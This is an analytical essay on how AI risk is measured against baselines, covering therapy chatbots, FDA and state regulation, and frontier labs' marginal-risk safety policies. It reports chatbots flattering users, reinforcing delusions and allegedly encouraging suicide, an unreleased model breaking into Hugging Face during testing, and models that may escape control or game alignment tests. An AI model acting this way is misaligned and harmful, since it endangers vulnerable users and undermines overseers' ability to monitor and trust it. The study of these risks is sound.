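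The company behind a companion app or general chatbot may also have commercial reasons to keep people talking. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist who spoke at the FDA meeting, warned that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A good therapist often has to disagree with a patient, especially one who is delusional or convinced that nothing can improve. General chatbots have improved since then, and one could turn out to be better than Therabot, but showing that would require its own trial.

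### The patient who refuses therapy

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee about generative AI for mental health, using an example that implied a baseline of no therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try a software version. The hypothetical product was for adults who weren't in therapy, and a doctor would prescribe it.

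For this patient, therapy isn't a realistic alternative, so a chatbot can be useful without being as good as a therapist. The committee agreed that chatbots could expand access, particularly in rural areas, but didn't think this justified accepting weak evidence. Members wanted chatbots compared with something more demanding than a waiting list. They also wanted measures of how well people function as well as how they feel, and counts of how often a chatbot misses signs of danger.

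The FDA then asked about selling the device over the counter, first to people already diagnosed with depression and then to people whom the chatbot itself would diagnose. The committee considered both much riskier. It discussed requiring trials to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. That requirement would be close to a human-performance baseline. It would also set a stricter standard where the access argument is strongest, since many buyers would have no doctor to prescribe the device.

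There is a good reason for this, though it may look backwards. A doctor who prescribes the chatbot knows that the patient has refused therapy, can check for other illnesses, and can intervene if things get worse. Without a doctor, nobody knows what the user's alternative was, and nobody may notice if the chatbot fails.

In August 2026 the FDA moved further toward using human performance as the baseline when it published a discussion paper on AI devices. The agency was considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) notes that the paper isn't guidance for manufacturers. A competency test would at least measure something that a comparison with a waiting list can't, such as whether the chatbot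 recognizes a crisis. But clinicians who pass their exams also have supervisors, licenses they can lose, and a limited number of patients.

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by late September 2026, none of which was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Most people who use chatbots for support therefore use products that the FDA hasn't assessed. The FDA's guidance on "general wellness" products lets companies offer software for purposes such as managing stress without device review, as long as they don't claim to treat a disorder.

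Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, asked the committee to affirm that such wellness products can remain "low risk". He argued that people were turning to AI because of unmet need and that well-designed products could help them. The need is real, but it doesn't make the product low-risk. The app's legal category stays the same when a user gets worse, and Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, pointed out at the same meeting that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

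### States that require a human

In August 2025, Illinois instead prohibited companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Like the EU AI Act, the Illinois law classifies systems mainly by what companies offer them for, so it isn't really a human-performance baseline. A chatbot that did better than every therapist in Illinois would still be illegal there if a company sold it as therapy. This makes the law easier to enforce than a standard that depends on clinical trials, and Illinois doesn't have to estimate what would have happened to people who get no therapy.

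Several other states have similar laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at this kind of AI, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. It includes only laws available from official sources, and not all of them are bans. Eleven states also require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer people in crisis to help.

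California nearly adopted stricter rules with SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and restricted how licensed therapists use AI (Ibarra, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). Joy Alafia, who heads the state's association of marriage and family therapists, said in a statement released by the Office of Senator Padilla that AI should "complement, not replace" a licensed clinician's training and ethics. Therapists have an interest in that standard, but they may still be right. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

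The Illinois approach and the FDA's both depend heavily on what a company says its product is for. A company that builds a therapy chatbot, tests it and calls it therapy faces a ban or a demanding review, while a company whose general-purpose chatbot has the same conversations mostly doesn't. If a ban on therapy apps leads people to use ChatGPT instead, then people using ChatGPT is what would happen without the apps, and the ban makes users safer only if ChatGPT is safer than the apps.

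### Allegations and evidence of harm

The most serious claims about chatbots are in lawsuits. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. The allegation alone doesn't establish the cause of his death. Establishing it depends partly on knowing what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT, which is a non-deployment baseline for one person and can't be determined from statistics.

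Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists. *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) presents the case as mainly about licensing. A state can win such a case without showing that a chatbot made anyone's condition worse, just as it can prosecute an unlicensed doctor whose patients recovered.

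Agnew and Ong presented evidence to the FDA committee that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous replies to people who mention suicide. Tests like theirs show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen to real users or how many of those users are harmed as a result.

In OpenAI's own tests, the share of ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm that followed the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91% after an update in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure harm, because a reply can break the guidelines without hurting anyone, or follow them and still fail to help.

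### 1.2 million people a week

In the same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave an estimate of how often such conversations occur. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

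OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the share hasn't changed, it now amounts to 1.8 million people a week. Some people will be counted in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 would overstate the yearly total.

Most of these people would presumably have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have found help because of it. The number measures how many people could be affected if ChatGPT handles these conversations badly, not how many it has harmed.

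OpenAI described conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare", which is fair as a share of all users. But suppose ChatGPT makes things seriously worse for 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure) of the 1.2 million people who mention suicide to it each week. That is 1,200 people a week, or only 1.5 per million users. If another 800 million people start using ChatGPT only for spreadsheets, the rate per user halves, but the same 1,200 people are still harmed. The rate among people who mention suicide is more informative because adding spreadsheet users doesn't lower it.

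Suppose also that ChatGPT seriously helps 1 in 100 of those 1.2 million people, or 12,000 a week, ten times as many as it harms. Switching it off would then be a terrible mistake, and the marginal risk for people in crisis would be well below zero. But 1,200 serious harms a week is not minimal, and a company that could prevent half of them by paying for more staff or better testing should do so.

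### When something is worse than nothing

The claim that a chatbot is better than nothing applies only when the user would otherwise have no support. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA committee that chatbots can divert people from proven treatments. Becker described patients whose attachment to an AI had undermined their plans to see more of other people. These warnings and clinical anecdotes don't show how often chatbots displace treatment or human contact.

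It is possible to work out how common it would have to be. Let *g* be the average benefit of a chatbot over no care, *h* the average benefit of a therapist over no care, and *s* the share of users who would have seen a therapist but use the chatbot instead. The others gain *g*, and the displaced users lose *h* − *g*, so the average effect is:

(1 − s) × g − s × (h − g) = g − s × h

A chatbot does more good than harm on average only if the share of its users for whom it displaces therapy is less than the chatbot's benefit divided by a therapist's benefit, with both benefits measured against no care. Therabot's benefit for depression was about 3.7 points over a waiting list. If a therapist's benefit were 6 points (an invented figure), Therabot would still help on average unless it displaced therapy for more than 62% of its users. A general chatbot with a benefit of 1 point would be harmful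 on average if it displaced therapy for more than 17% of its users.

Nearly three quarters of Therabot's users weren't receiving medication or other treatment at the time of the trial, according to Dartmouth. Even if all the others had dropped their care for the chatbot, which there is no reason to think, the share would be just over a quarter, well under 62%. But people who aren't in treatment may have been about to look for it. Someone who spends six months with a chatbot before calling a therapist loses part of the benefit of therapy, and nobody will record that delay as displacement.

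The average can also hide who ends up worse off. The people most likely to have seen a therapist without the chatbot may be the most seriously ill, and a mild improvement for many others doesn't make up for a suicidal person losing treatment. A chatbot can also harm people who wouldn't have seen a therapist anyway. If it strengthens a user's delusion, *g* is negative for that user, who would have been better off with no care.

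Whether no care is a fair baseline also depends on why people have no care. A health insurer that refuses to pay for therapists could use its untreated members as the baseline for a cheap chatbot. The same problem arose in Baltimore, where partial repairs looked good because landlords were unwilling to pay for full ones. Members of the FDA committee worried about a system in which poorer people get a chatbot while everyone else gets a human therapist. If human care is affordable and the insurer prefers not to provide it, the chatbot should be compared with that care.

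### People who really have no one

The strongest reply is that refusing to deploy a chatbot doesn't increase the number of therapists. With 1,600 patients per provider, doubling the number of providers would still leave 800 for each, and training them would take years, too late for someone who is depressed now. Society has already failed that person by not offering something better, and withholding a useful tool for that reason would harm them again.

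This seems right for many people, and some evidence supports it. The Peterson Institute found that self-guided digital tools were clinically effective for people with mild to moderate depression and anxiety who weren't getting treatment, and generally saved money. These people gain little from a rule that a chatbot must match a therapist, because they won't be seeing one.

The reply supports offering people who lack care a tested chatbot with a quick route to a human when someone is in danger, but not an untested one. People with no alternative are also the least likely to have anyone nearby who notices when the chatbot goes wrong. A company can find out whether its chatbot is reaching these people by asking new users what they would otherwise have done and checking a few months later whether they stopped or postponed other care. Regulators could require these checks without first deciding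 whether a chatbot has to be as good as a therapist.

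## Frontier models compared with 2023 technology and with competitors

A frontier model can look safe compared with what dangerous people could already do without it, just as a therapy chatbot can look safe compared with no care at all. The harms that worry frontier developers most are catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can calculate a rate from past events the way researchers did for Waymo's crashes. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London research nonprofit GovAI, developers increasingly assess marginal risk instead. An analyst who can't estimate how likely a catastrophe is may still be able to tell whether a new model makes it more likely.

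### The 2024 debate on open-weight models

The term "marginal risk" became common in AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After releasing such a model, the developer can't monitor its users or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. Critics warned that these models could help people commit fraud, spread disinformation or make weapons, and defenders replied that a search engine could too.

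*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with an open model than with closed models or older technology. The method makes this comparison because nearly any useful tool can help somebody do harm. An analyst describes the threat and the risk and defenses that exist without open models, then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had mostly skipped some of these steps, so the research couldn't establish how large the marginal risk was.

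They saw little evidence of added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but more from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. Their finding on software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra isn't an open-weight model, but its abilities show how quickly a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date.

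### People with a model and people with only the internet

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, give everyone the same task, and compare the scores. The difference is the model's "uplift". The internet-only group represents a world without the model, much as the referral group in the ACCESS eye trial represented clinics without the AI test.

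OpenAI published an early study of this kind in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and fifty students answered questions about biological threats, half of them with GPT-4 and half without. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It also tested whether people could find information, which is very different from being able to use it in a laboratory.

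Laboratory trials measure uplift more directly than quick tests do, but they are slow. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer provide strong evidence that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic also supported a long wet-lab trial, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a trial ends, the developer has already replaced the tested model with a more powerful one.

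The control group changes as well. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so a volunteer who has "only the internet" gets a good deal of help from AI unless researchers block those answers. Blocking them means comparing the model with an internet that no longer exists, but allowing them shrinks the measured uplift without making the model any less dangerous.

### Before AI, the previous model and the best competitor

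Suppose a new model lets 20% of volunteers complete a test task that stands in for something dangerous. These invented figures show its marginal contribution against three baselines:

| Baseline | Volunteers who succeed | New model's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only, before modern AI | 5% | +15 percentage points |
| The developer's previous model | 17% | +3 points |
| The best model a competitor has released | 20% | None |

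The before-AI comparison measures how much the technology as a whole has changed what people can do. A comparison with the previous model measures what this release changes if people would otherwise have kept using the old one. A comparison with a competitor's model does so if they would otherwise have used that model. All three could be accurate, but the comparison with a competitor will be the most convenient for a company that wants to release its model.

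The baselines also differ in how they change over time. The before-AI figure stays at 5%, so any later model can be compared with it. The previous-model baseline depends on the developer's own releases, so a careless release makes the next one look better. The competitor baseline depends on rivals, who may have no interest in safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) fixes the date of its baseline for one threat, novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the capability threshold for this threat if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 to explain "otherwise." Without a fixed date, the baseline would include newer models. Once one of them could do the specialists' work, teams would no longer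 "otherwise" need a specialist, and the next model would seem to add nothing.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also uses past progress as a baseline. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI research. For the second condition, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

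In July 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI would cross the threshold if it merely made up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace as researchers ran out of easy ideas, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the main worry is a sudden runaway, but it also means that AI could be responsible for half of the field's progress without crossing the threshold.

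### Anthropic drops its absolute limit

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. This was a limit on absolute risk, and it implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the limit.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic also removed the promise because it couldn't tell for certain whether its models had passed some thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might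 be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's old commitment always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so Anthropic isn't quite right to describe it now as one made without regard to what other developers did. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly toward global catastrophe. From October 2024 it was much broader. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its addition to the risk would be small.

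The more important change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker commitments and promises stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started from strong future protections and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The protections it already had stay in place. Anthropic promises to delay development for safety only for "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research, and only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It must also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safety measure when the cost is similar, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so.

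Anthropic dropped its limit on absolute risk but committed to reporting that risk. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must estimate the risk that remains after its mitigations and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation.

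The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve them. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current when it updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

Disclosing a marginal argument is better than using it quietly, but Anthropic itself decides whether absolute risk is high and whether the comparison played a "major role". Disclosure is also much easier than a pause. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying deployment wouldn't get the same reaction. They still came to view the new policy more favorably, mainly because they thought that the risk reports and a published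 list of safety goals would make Anthropic more transparent. A company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold if that would commit it to a pause, and to understate the risk it adds if an escape clause would then let it continue.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

By October 2025, at least six companies had referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models in their safety policies. The table shows Anthropic's current policy and the clauses that Williams and colleagues collected from the other five.

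| Company | Version | What the company compares its model with | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Other developers' models and safeguards | It may proceed despite high industry-wide risk, with more disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | It may reduce its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | It may lower its security level |
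| Meta | February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | The model isn't "critical" if the catastrophe could happen anyway |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | It considers the added capability |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | It looks for a material increase |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a model, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back this up.

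The clause may not last, because on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had shown the growing risk: early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) explains that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the site during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

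OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it classified Astra as critical in September. That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company had introduced safety cases by November. An aviation-style safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, so pointing to a more dangerous rival wouldn't be sufficient. It isn't yet clear whether OpenAI's version will allow that argument.

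Google DeepMind has partly moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Its first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, and in September 2025 it removed that line. But it kept the view that some mitigations do society little good unless the whole industry uses them, and it may still relax security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker protection.

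Meta's clause shows that a purely marginal test can give odd results. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, then neither model is critical when the clause is read literally, because the catastrophe could still happen with the other one. If only one company had released its model, that model would have been critical.

The EU has accepted a limited version of this reasoning. Its code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read the code's sixth commitment, on security, as allowing comparison with open models. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model less capable than one anybody can download. It is less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The case for allowing it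 is weaker, because a model that millions of people use can hurt them regardless of what other models they could download.

### Three reckless developers

Companies have a real argument for looking at their competitors, and it is strongest when the world is already in great danger. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The world escapes only if all three avoid it, so the total risk is:

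1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 99.2%

If one developer stops, the other two still leave a risk of 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. If a regulator allowed each company to add up to five points, all three would pass.

Restraint by a single developer doesn't achieve much here either. If one of the three spends heavily on safety and cuts its own risk from 80% to 10%, the total risk falls only to 96.4%. If all three do so, it falls to 27.1%, which is a strong argument for a rule that binds every developer.

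The result depends a lot on how dangerous the developers are:

| Each developer's own risk | Total with three developers | Total if one stops | What each adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.98 points |
| 20% | 48.8% | 36% | 12.8 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96% | 3.2 points |

When risks are small, each developer's marginal risk is nearly the same as its absolute risk, so a developer can't excuse its own risk by pointing to the others. That excuse works only when total risk is very high. A marginal figure alone also doesn't show how high total risk is. Three developers with a risk of about 3.4% each would also add 3.2 percentage points each, but the total would be about 10% instead of 99%. This is a good reason for Anthropic's duty to disclose high absolute risk.

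Real developers aren't independent. If they all use the same flawed training method, their models may fail together, and each developer adds even less risk than this calculation suggests. If their models make one another more dangerous, each adds more. A developer that stops may also slow its rivals by reducing competitive pressure, or it may just lose its customers to them.

Safety also costs money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, and a competitor that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for training. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and wants developers to adopt shared thresholds that each must meet before going further.

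In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the world with a broader baseline, one in which Anthropic "didn't exist". He hopes to lower risk across the industry by showing that careful practices are possible, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. If that works, a company's restraint does more good than the three-developer calculation shows. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and the company has an interest in believing that such a world would be worse.

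Courts sometimes reject the excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his fatal illness. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have died anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise a careless owner could escape liability because other owners were careless too.

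### What a company doesn't know about its rivals

The three-developer example assumed that everyone had the correct numbers. Williams and colleagues argue that a real company would have trouble getting them. It would first have to establish that a rival's model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in 2025, it was unsure whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may also leave things out of their announcements, use tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate.

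The company would then have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, for commercial reasons or so that attackers can't study them, and different methods can protect equally well. A rival's model may therefore look less protected than it is. Competition makes these mistakes more likely, because a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards.

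Even with perfect information, the argument would fail for some harms. Accidents, for example, increase with the number of people exposed. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users each year without a certain safeguard, and 1 in a million with it. A rival with 100 million users drops the safeguard and harms 1,000 people a year, while a larger company with 400 million users keeps it and harms 400. If the larger company also drops it, that company will harm 4,000 people a year, and the combined total will rise from 1,400 to 5,000. The safeguard protects the larger company's users equally well whether or not the rival uses it.

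The argument works better for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one model. But it holds only if the attacker knows that the unprotected model exists, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Someone who can use a chatbot may not know how to run a large open-weight model. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

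Comparing a model with its competitors works worst as a baseline for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and another developer adds a second with the same risk, the chance that at least one escapes almost doubles. Escaped systems might also cooperate or exchange code.

When companies compare themselves with their competitors, the least responsible one can also set the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's partly prevents this. Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. But a third company that followed no such rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline industry in which a manufacturer could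 persuade its regulator to relax a safety rule because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under GAMAB, but they do so to stop safety from getting worse.

### Twenty small steps

Standards can also slip without a reckless competitor. Suppose a developer releases 20 models, and each is 5% riskier than the one before. Nobody at the company would call 5% a meaningful increase. After 20 releases, the risk is:

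1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the original

The company would have broken a promise never to exceed twice the risk of its original model at the fifteenth release, but all 20 releases would have met a promise to add only a little risk over the previous model. This risk creep can also happen across companies, when each allows itself to be slightly riskier than whichever rival released a model last.

Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of a set of difficult test questions, and a model that is 5% riskier does so for 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a company needs roughly this many independent questions for each model:

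n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the difference between failure rates of 10% and 10.5% takes about 58,000 questions, but only about 80 are needed to distinguish the original model from its twentieth successor, which fails on 26.5%. A company that tests each release only against the last could therefore run thousands of questions every time, find no significant difference, and honestly report that nothing had changed. A much smaller test against the original model would reveal the problem. The FDA's chain of eye tests avoided a similar problem because manufacturers kept comparing new products with expert graders.

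A fixed baseline has drawbacks, though. Someone has to keep the original model running, and a test written for 2023 models may be too easy to tell newer ones apart, or may not cover what they can now do. A company can update its tests, but it then has to run the new ones on the old model too to keep the comparison. Real risk also doesn't rise by a steady 5%. Better safeguards can make a more capable model safer than the last, and a developer should get credit for that.

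Comparing every release with a 2023 model doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. A model could be only slightly more dangerous than its 2023 predecessor and still be too dangerous if two billion people used it. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they object to using it to justify lowering one company's safeguards because another company has lowered its own.

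### An absolute claim and its reviewers

Anthropic has also made claims about its models that don't depend on what competitors do. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being detected, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about.

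METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

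The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement. If safeguards kept the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe. But if the risk was low because the models had limited capabilities, the conclusion will stop holding as models improve, and Anthropic will need a new argument for the next one. A comparison with a competitor's model could have hidden this problem, because both companies' models might have been safe only because they were limited.

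The review wasn't a fully independent audit, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

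Absolute claims can also be compared over time. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models committing sabotage was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later its assessment was "low". The two reports don't cover exactly the same danger, and neither rating is numerical, so the change is only weak evidence of a difference in risk. But readers can at least see that the rating changed, which they couldn't if Anthropic had only claimed each year that its model was no worse than its rivals.

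Such claims are hard to verify. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Comparing models with a competitor's has the same problem. A company that can't measure how likely its own model is to turn against people can't measure this for a rival's model either, and it usually can't look inside the rival's model.
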